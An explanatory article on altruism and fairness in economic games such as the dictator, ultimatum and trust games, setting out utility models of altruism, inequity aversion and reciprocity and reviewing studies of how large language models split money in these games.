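# Altruism and fairness in large language models, and how they play competitive games

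## The games, the human results and how language models are trained

Economists study altruism and fairness by having people play short games for money. Researchers now have large language models, the text-predicting programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. A model given 100 dollars to divide with a stranger who has no say often hands over nearly half. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model from Meta, gave away 46.4% on average. Would such a model also hold back in a game that it can win only if another player loses? Answering this requires knowing how the games differ and how models are trained.

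### Giving and cooperating

The division just described is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, divides a sum, and the other must take whatever the dictator leaves. A dictator who cares only about its own payoff gives nothing. The other player can't retaliate, so there is no tactical reason to give, and researchers therefore commonly treat the size of the gift as a measure of altruism.

Most people give something. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 25 years of evidence from more than a hundred experiments. The average gift was about 28% of the sum, though dictators gave nothing about 36% of the time. Giving drops by about half when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2014 re-analysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann. They confirmed Engel's results, except that they found a significant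 effect of letting the dictator also take money from the other player, where Engel had found none. The 28% average is therefore a fair benchmark only for the plain version of the game.

Only one side acts in the dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma both do, at the same time, and each chooses to cooperate or to defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, put 25 models through 38 games and used these payoffs, in points, with your own payoff first:

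| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A selfish player therefore defects whatever it expects the other to do, and two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5 here), R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector.

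Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its score from 3 points to 5 by defecting while the other cooperates. The definition only requires stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to the meta-analyses that Affonso cites. When the same two players meet for a known number of rounds, selfish reasoning leads both to defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Human players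 cooperate anyway, though less as the rounds go on, and typically still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round.

A public goods game poses much the same problem for a group. Suppose four players have 10 dollars each and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. Players get back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Yet if all four contribute everything, they leave with 20 dollars each. A free-rider who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything leaves with 25. According to Affonso, real players contribute 37.7% of their money on average. Economists call both games social dilemmas because each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

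In the trust game, the players move one after the other, and both start with 10 dollars. The first player, the trustor, may send any part of her money to the second, the trustee, and the experimenter triples what she sends. The trustee then returns any amount he likes. If the trustor sends all 10 dollars, the trustee has 40 and can keep it all. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish trustor who expects this sends nothing.

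In the trust game experiment that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people send depends on whether the other player is real or simulated. In the human baseline Affonso uses for comparison, trustors send about half of their money and trustees return about 37% of the tripled amount, or roughly $1.11 for every dollar sent. A trustor may therefore send money only because she expects to get it back, so the trustee's repayment is a clearer sign of something other than self-interest.

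### Ultimatums and bargaining

The ultimatum game is like the dictator game, except that the second player can reject the proposed division, in which case both get nothing. A responder offered 2 dollars out of 10 chooses between an 8–2 split and nothing for either player. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers the smallest positive amount possible.

That prediction needs more than Nash equilibrium. Güth and Kocher (2013) explain in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any division can be an equilibrium of this game. Suppose a responder plans to turn down anything under 5 dollars and a proposer offers exactly 5. The proposer gets nothing by offering less, and the responder gains nothing by lowering her demand, so neither has a reason to change alone. But the responder's threat is empty, because if she cared only about money,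 she would accept an offer of 4 dollars. Backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back from it, rules out such threats and leaves only the near-zero offer.

Human responders do reject low offers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% of the sum and a rejection rate of 16.2%. An equal split is the most common offer. Güth and Kocher report that the acceptance rate falls as offers shrink and gets close to zero for offers below 20%.

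Groups vary a good deal around those averages. Oosterbeek and colleagues mention one group of 21 people in Peru who offered 26% on average and one group of 11 in Japan who offered 51%. The size of the stakes matters little. The offered share falls by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest sums in their data, measured against national income per head. How the players got their roles can matter more. When Güth and Tietz auctioned off the two roles in the 1980s, equal splits almost disappeared and responders got around a third.

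An offer of 40% may not reflect much kindness. Given how often people reject low offers, a proposer who wants only money also does best by offering between 40% and half. Average offers drop from about 40% in ultimatum games to about 28% in dictator games, where nobody can reject anything. This suggests that part of the ultimatum offer is caution about rejection, though the two averages come from different sets of experiments. The rejections are harder to explain by self-interest. A responder who turns down 2 dollars gives up that money to leave the proposer with nothing, and as Güth and Kocher point out, a wish to maximize the two players' total cannot explain that either.

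Oosterbeek and colleagues left out studies in which no real money was at stake, whereas language models play for imaginary dollars. Unpaid versions of the ultimatum game have given roughly similar results with people, but this difference still makes any comparison between people and models inexact.

In a bargaining game, players gain by agreeing but disagree about how to divide the gain. The ultimatum game is about the simplest example. Another is the Nash demand game, in which two players each write down a demand on 100 dollars at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, as with demands of 60 and 50, both get nothing. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, including 99 and 1, so selfishness alone doesn't determine what to ask for. A selfish player should demand whatever it expects the other to leave,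 so two players who care nothing for fairness can still split the money evenly if both expect an even split.

Other bargaining games run over several rounds, and the sum shrinks each time the players fail to agree. Güth and Kocher describe a two-round design from 1985 in which only a quarter of the money remained in the second round and the players swapped roles. By backward induction, the first player should offer about a quarter of the original sum, because the second player could claim nearly all of what remained in the second round. Binmore and colleagues, who ran the experiment, thought this a reasonable prediction once people had a little practice, but most later work has contradicted them. Güth and Tietz tried versions in which theory left one player with only a tenth of the original sum, and no pair ever agreed to that split.

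Eric Johnson and colleagues found one reason in 2002, by tracking which figures players looked up on a screen. Players made their early offers before looking at the sums available in later rounds, which they needed to work out what a selfish player would do. So someone can look fair because they haven't done that calculation, and the same could be true of a language model.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player A wins a dollar from player B, and if they differ, B wins a dollar from A. The payoffs always add up to zero, so no agreement can make both players better off. This is called a zero-sum game or, when there are two players, a strictly competitive game.

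A selfish player has to be unpredictable here. Suppose A showed heads 60% of the time. B could then show tails every round, win about 60 rounds in 100 and finish 20 dollars ahead. Only an even mix of heads and tails gives the opponent nothing to exploit, so in the game's one Nash equilibrium both players mix evenly and break even on average.

The dictator game is similar in that every dollar one side gives up is a dollar the other side gains. But the dictator has no opponent to outguess, and the rules don't define the result as a win or a loss. We therefore can't tell from a 46-dollar gift alone how the same model would play when it is rewarded for beating an opponent.

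### How a model is made

A language model begins as a neural network whose weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a story about two strangers and 100 dollars, it writes the kind of continuation that its training text makes likely.

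Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score can come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), from a program that checks a maths answer, or from the result of a game. Training a model through games against copies of itself is called self-play. Developers combine and repeat these stages in different ways, so two post-trained models may have been trained quite differently.

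### What "at initialisation" can mean

Whether a model is altruistic "at initialisation" depends on whether that means the network with its random weights, the base model, or the starting policy.

A network with random weights has no disposition to be fair or selfish that later training could keep or remove. If asked to divide 100 dollars, it outputs a jumble of tokens, and any number among them would be there by chance.

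The base model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about sharing, haggling and cheating, and may well have picked up a habit of even splits from it. This is awkward to test because a base model continues the text of a question, where an assistant would answer it. A small change in wording can make it continue as if it were writing a different kind of document, such as a game theory textbook instead of a children's story.

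A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the starting policy is the model's policy at the first step of reinforcement learning in a game. Often the starting model is an assistant that has already been through post-training, but a developer can also start from a base model. Zhang and colleagues measured the 46.4% in an "Instruct" model, which is Meta's label for the post-trained version. That figure therefore describes one possible starting policy and doesn't show whether the base model would have been as generous.

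## What altruism, fairness and reciprocity each mean

Someone who hands over half of 100 dollars may want the other player to have more money, dislike being ahead, or want to repay a kindness. Economists separate these motives by writing each as a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. The player then picks the outcome with the highest score. The formula describes only choices, not feelings, so it can be fitted to a person or to a language model.

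### Altruism

In the simplest version of altruism, a player who gets x dollars while the other player gets y dollars has the utility

U = x + a·y

The altruism weight a measures how much a player values one unit of the other player's payoff relative to one unit of its own. A selfish player has a = 0. A player with a = 0.4 values a dollar for the other player as much as 40 cents for itself.

Suppose this player is the dictator and has 100 dollars to divide. Each dollar it gives away lowers its utility by 1 and raises it by a. If a is below 1, it gives nothing, and if a is above 1, it gives everything. If a equals 1, it is indifferent between all splits, so no value of a makes an even split the single best choice.

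That result depends on the formula being linear. If money matters less to a player the more they already have, the formula could instead be U = log x + a·log y, and the best gift would be a/(1 + a) of the sum. That is 28% at a = 0.39 and half at a = 1. An even split is evidence against linear altruism, but an altruist of this other type with a = 1 would also choose it.

### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones behind. For two players their formula is

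U = x − alpha·max(y − x, 0) − beta·max(x − y, 0)

The first "max" term is the amount by which the player is behind, or zero if it isn't behind, and the second is the amount by which it is ahead, or zero if it isn't ahead. Alpha measures how much being behind bothers the player, and beta measures how much being ahead does. Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is no larger than alpha and is at least 0 but less than 1. A player with a beta of 1 would throw away a dollar of its own just to shrink its lead, which they find implausible. They put no upper limit on alpha. A player who is behind and has an alpha of 4 would pay 1 dollar to make the other player lose 1.25.

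When an inequity-averse dictator is ahead, giving away 1 dollar narrows its lead by 2, because its own pile shrinks by 1 and the other player's grows by 1. The gift costs 1 and is worth 2·beta to the dictator, so it gives nothing if beta is below 1/2. If beta is above 1/2, it gives exactly half, or 50 dollars, because giving more would cost money and also put it behind.

In a 1994 experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, about 20% gave half and the other 60% gave something in between. The straight line doesn't predict that 60%, so Fehr and Schmidt drop it here too. If each extra dollar of lead bothers a dictator more than the one before, the dictator may give 20 or 30 dollars and accept the lead that remains.

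This makes averages hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could have reached its average gift of 46.4% by giving exactly half 93% of the time and nothing otherwise, which would fit the linear formula, or by giving about 46 dollars every time, which would not.

### The total and the worst-off

A player might also give because it wants the group to have more, or because it cares most about whoever has least. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, cover these motives with a weighted average of the two payoffs:

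U = (1 − w)·x + w·y

The weight w equals rho when the player is ahead and sigma when it is behind. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is the special case in which rho equals beta and sigma equals minus alpha, so an inequity-averse player who is behind wants the other to have less. In what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences, both weights are positive and rho is at least as large as sigma. Such a player always wants the other to get more, especially when the other is the poorer of the two.

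In the one-for-one dictator game, this player also gives half if rho is above 1/2 (and sigma below it), and nothing if rho is below 1/2. The even split is both the most equal outcome and the best one for the worst-off player, and the total is 100 dollars however the money is split. So a 50–50 split is evidence of a concern for fairness, but we can't tell from it which kind.

When people value things differently, a division can be fair in one sense but not in another. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three indivisible goods. Ann values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Bob at 35, 40 and 25 (the names are added here). A good can be left unallocated.

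| Aim | Ann gets | Bob gets | Value to Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values | Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 |
| Neither prefers the other's share | Good 1 | Good 2 | 45, 40 |
| Best for the worst-off | Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 |
| Largest total | Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 |

Hosseini and Khanna asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to work out the fairest allocation in problems like this one. The models rarely produced the most equal outcome, which people often favour. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose it when they were given a menu of options. Newer models may be better at working out allocations than these ones from 2024, but the difference suggests it is risky to infer a model's idea of fairness from one way of asking.

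### Reciprocity

None of the formulas so far includes how the other player has behaved. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, argued that this leaves out something important, since the same people who help those who are kind to them will also pay to hurt those who are unkind. If we leave out a term that the player's own choice can't affect, his utility function is

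U = x + (the other's kindness to me, as I see it) × (my kindness to the other)

A player's kindness is positive if they give the other player more than an equitable payoff and negative if they give less. When one player divides 100 dollars, the equitable payoff is 50, halfway between the most and the least they could give. Their kindness is the amount given minus 50, divided by the range of 100, so giving 80 scores 0.3 and giving 20 scores −0.3. The product of two negative kindness terms is positive, so a player who feels mistreated gains utility by being unkind in return.

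A player with only this motive gives nothing in the dictator game. The recipient makes no choice and so can't be kind or unkind, which makes the product zero whatever the dictator does. Gifts in the dictator game are therefore not evidence of reciprocity in Rabin's sense.

The words "as I see it" matter because kindness depends on what a player thinks the other was trying to do. Rabin's example is a couple who would like to spend the evening together, though he prefers opera and she prefers boxing. If she goes to the boxing and he thinks she expects to meet him there, he sees her choice as good for both of them and goes too. If he thinks she knows he is going to the opera, he sees her as giving up their evening together to spite him, and he may stay at the opera to spite her back. Her action is the same in both cases, so a utility function that depends only on the players' actions can't produce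 both of his responses.

This makes Rabin's theory harder to apply. Fehr and Schmidt point out that it covers only two-player games and predicts poorly when players move in turn. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, it allows the second player to cooperate even after seeing the first defect, which people almost never do.

Charness and Rabin use a cruder version that is easier to test. They subtract an amount, theta, from both rho and sigma when the other player has misbehaved. In one of their games, player B chooses between 400 units of money for each player and an outcome with 750 for player A and 375 for B. When only B had a choice, 48% of players in Barcelona and 50% at Berkeley gave up 25 units to help A. In another version, A could first take 550 for each player but passed it up, leaving the choice to B. Only 7% of players in Barcelona and 18% at Berkeley then made the sacrifice. B's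 options were the same in both versions, so a theory based on final payoffs alone can't explain the drop.

### Telling the motives apart

Lowering the price of giving helps distinguish altruism from inequity aversion, because it can make an altruist give more and an inequity-averse player give less. Suppose the dictator starts with 100 dollars and the experimenter triples whatever the dictator gives. A linear altruist with a = 0.4 gave nothing before the change, but it now values each dollar it gives at 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 dollars of its own, so it gives everything. An inequity-averse dictator with a beta of 0.6 gave 50 dollars before and now gives 25, because that leaves both players with 75.

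Another is to look at rejections in the ultimatum game. A linear altruist (with a at or above zero) accepts any positive offer, since rejecting it takes money from both players. An inequity-averse responder who is offered s dollars out of 100, with s below 50, gets s − alpha·(100 − 2s) by accepting and zero by rejecting. It therefore rejects any share below

alpha/(1 + 2·alpha)

This threshold is 25% when alpha is 0.5, a third when alpha is 1 and about 44% when alpha is 4, and it stays below half however large alpha gets.

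The table below shows what each type of player does with 100 dollars.

| Player | Gift, one for one | Gift, tripled | Offered 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Accepts |
| Linear altruist (a = 0.4) | 0 | 100 | Accepts |
| Inequity-averse (alpha = 0.5, beta = 0.6) | 50 | 25 | Rejects |
| Social-welfare (rho = 0.6, sigma = 0.1) | 50 | 25 | Accepts |
| Reciprocal only | 0 | 0 | Rejects if the motive is strong enough |

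Inequity aversion and reciprocity can both explain why a responder turns down 10 dollars. If the responder is otherwise selfish and the proposer has misbehaved, Charness and Rabin's theta has the same effect as alpha and gives the same rejection threshold. To separate the two motives, researchers need low offers that don't result from an unkind choice. Fehr and Schmidt describe a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount in which a random device made some of the offers. Some responders still rejected unequal offers, as inequity aversion predicts, but responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer, so both motives seem to affect what responders accept.

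Charness and Rabin's results are harder for inequity aversion to explain. They let 36 people choose between taking 200 while the other player got 800, and leaving both with nothing. All 36 took the 200. Fehr and Schmidt's own estimates from ultimatum games put alpha at 0.5 or more for 70% of people, and their model predicts that all of those people would refuse a 20% share. Even when the other player had first turned down a split of 500 each, only 9% chose nothing. Rejection rates for such offers are far higher in ordinary ultimatum games, so reciprocity doesn't fully explain the difference either, as Charness and Rabin acknowledge.

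Raising the stakes could also help distinguish the formulas. In the linear formulas, multiplying all the money by a million doesn't change the predicted choices, because the rejection threshold is a share of the total. In Rabin's formula, the kindness terms stay the same size while the money grows, so a responder who rejects 10 cents out of a dollar may well accept 1 million dollars out of 10 million. People's offers change little over the stakes that experimenters have tried, but few experimenters can afford to test stakes in the millions.

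The prisoner's dilemma is of limited help in detecting reciprocity, because inequity aversion can produce the same behaviour. With the payoffs given earlier, an inequity-averse player with a beta above 0.4 cooperates if it expects cooperation, because it prefers 3 points each to winning 5 to 0, which is worth 5 − 5·beta to it. If it expects defection, it defects. It appears to return good for good and bad for bad, but its formula doesn't include the other player's intentions. A linear altruist whose a is above 2/3 cooperates in both cases.

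### Cases that don't fit neatly

An inequity-averse dictator never gives more than half, and one with social-welfare preferences does so only if sigma is at least 1/2. A linear altruist who gives at all wants to give everything. So a gift of 60 dollars fits none of these formulas in the one-for-one game, though an altruist with the logarithmic utility function and an a of 1.5 would choose it. The gift might also be a mistake. In the ultimatum game, every player in the table except perhaps the reciprocal one would accept an offer above 50%. Inequity aversion can't explain a rejection because, with beta below 1, a player prefers being ahead to getting nothing.

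A selfish proposer can make an offer that looks almost perfectly fair, because responders may reject a lower one. Fehr and Schmidt suppose that 30% of responders accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter, 30% on a third and 10% on four-ninths. A selfish proposer with 100 dollars then does best by offering a third, which 90% of responders accept, and earns 60 dollars on average. Every responder accepts four-ninths, but that offer leaves the proposer with about 56 dollars. If 20% of responders insisted on four-ninths and 20% on a third, offering a third would earn only about 53 dollars on average, so the proposer would do better to offer 45 dollars and keep a certain 55.

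The difference shows when the same player also plays the dictator game. The selfish proposer offers 45 dollars when the other player can reject and gives nothing when it can't, while a player with a beta above 1/2 gives half in both games. But giving nothing as a dictator doesn't prove that a player is completely selfish, because under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, a player with a beta of 0.4 does the same and offers about 44 dollars as a proposer.

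A player may split money evenly because it has learned a rule, without any regard for what the other player ends up with. In an ordinary dictator game, it makes the same choice as an inequity-averse player with a beta above 1/2. If the experimenter triples the gift, the rule-following player still gives 50 of its 100 dollars and ends up with 50 to the other player's 150, whereas the inequity-averse player would give 25, leaving both with 75. This test can't identify a rule-following player by itself, because an altruist with the logarithmic utility function and a = 1 also gives 50 however much the gift is multiplied.

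Language models may well be like this. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, report estimates for GPT-4o from prisoner's dilemmas played in turn, trust games and ultimatum games. Its aversion to being ahead was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its aversion to being behind was 0.18, compared with 0.16. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, these values imply that GPT-4o would give half as a dictator and reject offers below about 13%. Yet its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, which is odd for a player that supposedly weighs one payoff against another. As Chen and colleagues note, a few parameters can summarise any set of choices. An estimated beta is informative about a preference only if it also predicts the model's choices in games that weren't used to estimate it.

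## How language models split money

Early experiments on how language models share money used only one or two models. In 2023, Chan, Riché and Clifton tested how cooperative GPT-3 was, and Phelps and Russell checked whether GPT-3.5 would follow instructions to be altruistic, competitive or selfish. Brookins and DeBacker had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and found that it chose much as people do, with a leaning towards fairness. Later researchers tested more models (25 in Affonso's case), varied the wording and the stakes, and had models respond to offers as well as make them. Their results vary much more. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 gave away only 6 to 21% of the money as a dictator when its instructions recommended giving as little as possible.

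### Dictator games in neutral wording

In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the split, so fear of rejection can't explain a gift. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran this game with eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Small changes in phrasing can change a model's answer, so they wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit (such as dollars, litres of water or kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's request.

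Most models typically split the money evenly, whatever the amount, unit or system prompt. Giving half is close to the 46.4% that Zhang and colleagues measured for Llama and well above the human average of about 28%. When models departed from half, they usually gave more. Grok 3 mini, Gemini and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, and only Qwen 2.5 7B often kept more for itself.

An even split is consistent with inequity aversion, concern for the worst-off, or a learned rule of dividing by two. Einwiller and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these because the other player always received one dollar for each dollar the model gave up. Gifts above half rule out inequity aversion but are consistent with an altruist who values the other player's money more than its own. That would be unusual in a person but is perhaps less surprising in a program that has no use for money.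 Einwiller and colleagues mention three possible explanations: a lack of self-interest, biases from training, and a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer.

Some of the variation doesn't look like a preference. Gemini gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though the two mean the same thing. It also gave larger shares as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give smaller ones. Claude 3 Haiku gave close to half in almost every case.

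Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually made little difference. But the much longer prompt DeepSeek wrote for its own chatbot made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous. A model may therefore split money differently in a commercial product than when researchers query it directly.

### Ultimatum offers

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, tested six models as both proposers and responders in the ultimatum game. The sums were 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. The model either played for itself or advised a person, against either a person or another AI. As responders, the models gave the lowest share they would accept. Discarding incomplete and inconsistent answers left between 779 and 1,600 proposals from each model.

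| Model | Average offer | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer about 40% on average. Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' behaviour into three patterns. In the payoff-maximising pattern, the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder accepts nearly anything. In the human-like pattern, the proposer offers close to half and the responder rejects low offers. In the altruistic pattern, the proposer offers more than half. The same model can show different patterns in different situations.

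The averages are misleading because they combine very different offers. Llama 3.3 70B's average of 44% is similar to what people offer, but it offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI and only about 20% when it advised a person playing against one. One possible reason is that the model has a user's interests to protect only when it gives advice.

The size of the stakes had a large effect on most of the models' offers. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the average offer by about 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, 9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 5 for both DeepSeek and Mistral. GPT-5 mini's offers barely changed, and Gemma's rose by about 6 points. The linear formulas for altruism and inequity aversion predict no change, and people's offers usually fall only slightly as stakes rise.

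Only four of the six models in Araujo and Uhlig's regressions fit their description of the models as more generous towards people than towards other AIs. Facing a person instead of an AI raised the offer by 27 points for DeepSeek, 13 for Llama 3.2 3B and about 7 for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. It made no clear difference for Llama 3.3 70B and lowered Gemma's offer by 24 points.

In a regression that allows the effect of the stakes to differ between situations, DeepSeek offered people about half at every stake, whether it was playing for itself or giving advice. When it advised a person facing an AI, it recommended offering about 10%. When both players were AIs, its offer fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. These choices would make sense for a selfish proposer who expects people to reject low offers and AIs to accept them, or for a proposer who cares what people get but not what AIs get. To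 distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to run the dictator game with both kinds of recipient.

Gemma's behaviour is harder to explain. According to the same regression, Gemma advised a person facing an AI to offer almost nothing out of $10 but about 86% of $10,000.

### Why offer more than half?

Araujo and Uhlig found that models most often mentioned the risk of rejection when explaining their offers. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep 1 dollar out of 10 and offer an AI the other 9, explaining that this made the person more likely to get something. But a guaranteed dollar is better than a chance of 5 dollars only if the AI would accept an even split less than a fifth of the time, and Mistral's own minimum as a responder averaged just under half.

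Fear of rejection could therefore explain these offers only if the model badly misjudges what responders accept. Its explanations give some evidence of poor reasoning. In some, it called the ultimatum game zero-sum, although both players lose if the responder rejects. In others, it appealed to tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although this game has only one round. Still, Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its offer.

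Araujo and Uhlig changed their emphasis between versions of their paper. In the January version, they suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made some models too polite. In the abstract of a later revision, they concluded that the "altruistic" offers reflect the risk of rejection. Their experiment can't show whether training caused the offers, because they didn't compare the same model before and after training.

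The models' answers as responders are another reason to doubt that a single preference explains each model. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, Mistral's minimum of 46.7% corresponds to an alpha of about 7, an extreme dislike of getting less than the other player. Such a player would never offer more than half, yet Mistral offered 62% on average. A strong altruist might offer 62%, but would accept any positive amount. GPT-5 mini is the most consistent of the six, because it offers little and accepts almost anything, as a selfish player would. Gemma, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B also named average minimums below 20%, and people often reject offers that low.

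Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of 25% or more, and that an AI accepts any offer that meets the average minimum the same model had named. If the responder is a person and there are 100 dollars to split, the proposer can keep at most 75. A proposer who offers 50 gives up a third of that, and one who offers 20 gives up all of it because the responder rejects the offer.

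By this measure, when the models advised one person playing against another, DeepSeek gave up about 31% of the achievable payoff, GPT-5 mini about 92% and Gemma all of it. GPT-5 mini and Gemma lost so much because they offered too little, so the estimate doesn't measure generosity. It also depends heavily on the 25% assumption. If some people would reject 25%, even a selfish proposer may do better by offering well above that.

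### Taking away the right to reject

Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both the dictator game and the ultimatum game to separate generosity from fear of rejection. They asked for 150 answers for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth, or about 3,000 per model. The stakes ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees (roughly $0.24 to $2,400).

The models' instructions came from a 2011 experiment in northeast India by Steffen Andersen and colleagues. Andersen's team worded them to draw out low offers, pointing out that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer and that a proposer should therefore offer the minimum. People's average offer fell from 24% when they were splitting 20 rupees to 12% when they were splitting 20,000. The models' offers can therefore be compared with those of Andersen's participants, but not with the usual human average of 40%.

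The table shows averages over the five stakes, calculated from Polachek and colleagues' results.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
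| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(There is some doubt about two of the names. In their list of software versions, Polachek and colleagues give GPT-5 for the model they call GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 for the one they call Opus 4.1.)

Like people, the first five models gave less when the other player couldn't reject the offer. Opus's offer fell nearly to zero, so the risk of rejection seems to explain most of what it gave before. GPT-5.1 still gave about three-quarters as much, which suggests that this risk explains only a small part of its offer.

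DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the ultimatum game that reasoning covered how little it could offer without being rejected. In one example, it cited the usual offer of 30 to 40% in real experiments, then settled on 5 rupees out of 20. So a model may copy offers reported in its training text without sharing the motives of the people who made them. Araujo and Uhlig checked their own models' explanations for copied results and concluded that copying played little or no role there.

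The other five models gave more when the recipient could not reject the offer. None of the motives described earlier gives a player a reason to offer less when the recipient can reject. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the games.

The instructions may be partly responsible, though. The ultimatum version contains a longer argument for a low offer than the dictator version does, so a model that simply follows advice could well offer less in that game. Running both games with neutral wording would help settle this.

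Some models' choices also changed erratically with the stakes. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 dictator games at each of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly 20% in all 300 games at 2,000 rupees. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Either pattern is hard to explain as a preference about money.

Details that hardly matter to people also had large effects on the models' offers. When the prompt mentioned 493 rupees of existing wealth, GPT-4 and Kimi lowered their ultimatum offers by about 15 percentage points, whereas wealth made no significant difference to Andersen's participants. All the prompts began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating that request near the end raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points and lowered Sonnet's by about 7.

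### Newer models

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the Chicago study on five consumer chatbots, with the same four kinds of match-up and the same stakes, and found much less extreme behaviour. Across 6,832 proposals, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro all averaged offers between 30% and 47%, close to what people offer. None kept nearly everything, as GPT-5 mini did, or gave away most of the money, as Llama 3.2 3B did.

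Model size or system prompts could explain this change, so it doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more human over time. Araujo and Uhlig ran five of their six models on an ordinary laptop, so those models were fairly small, whereas consumer chatbots are usually larger and come with their makers' own system prompts. An average between 30 and 47% could also come from very different splits in different situations, as Llama 3.3 70B's did.

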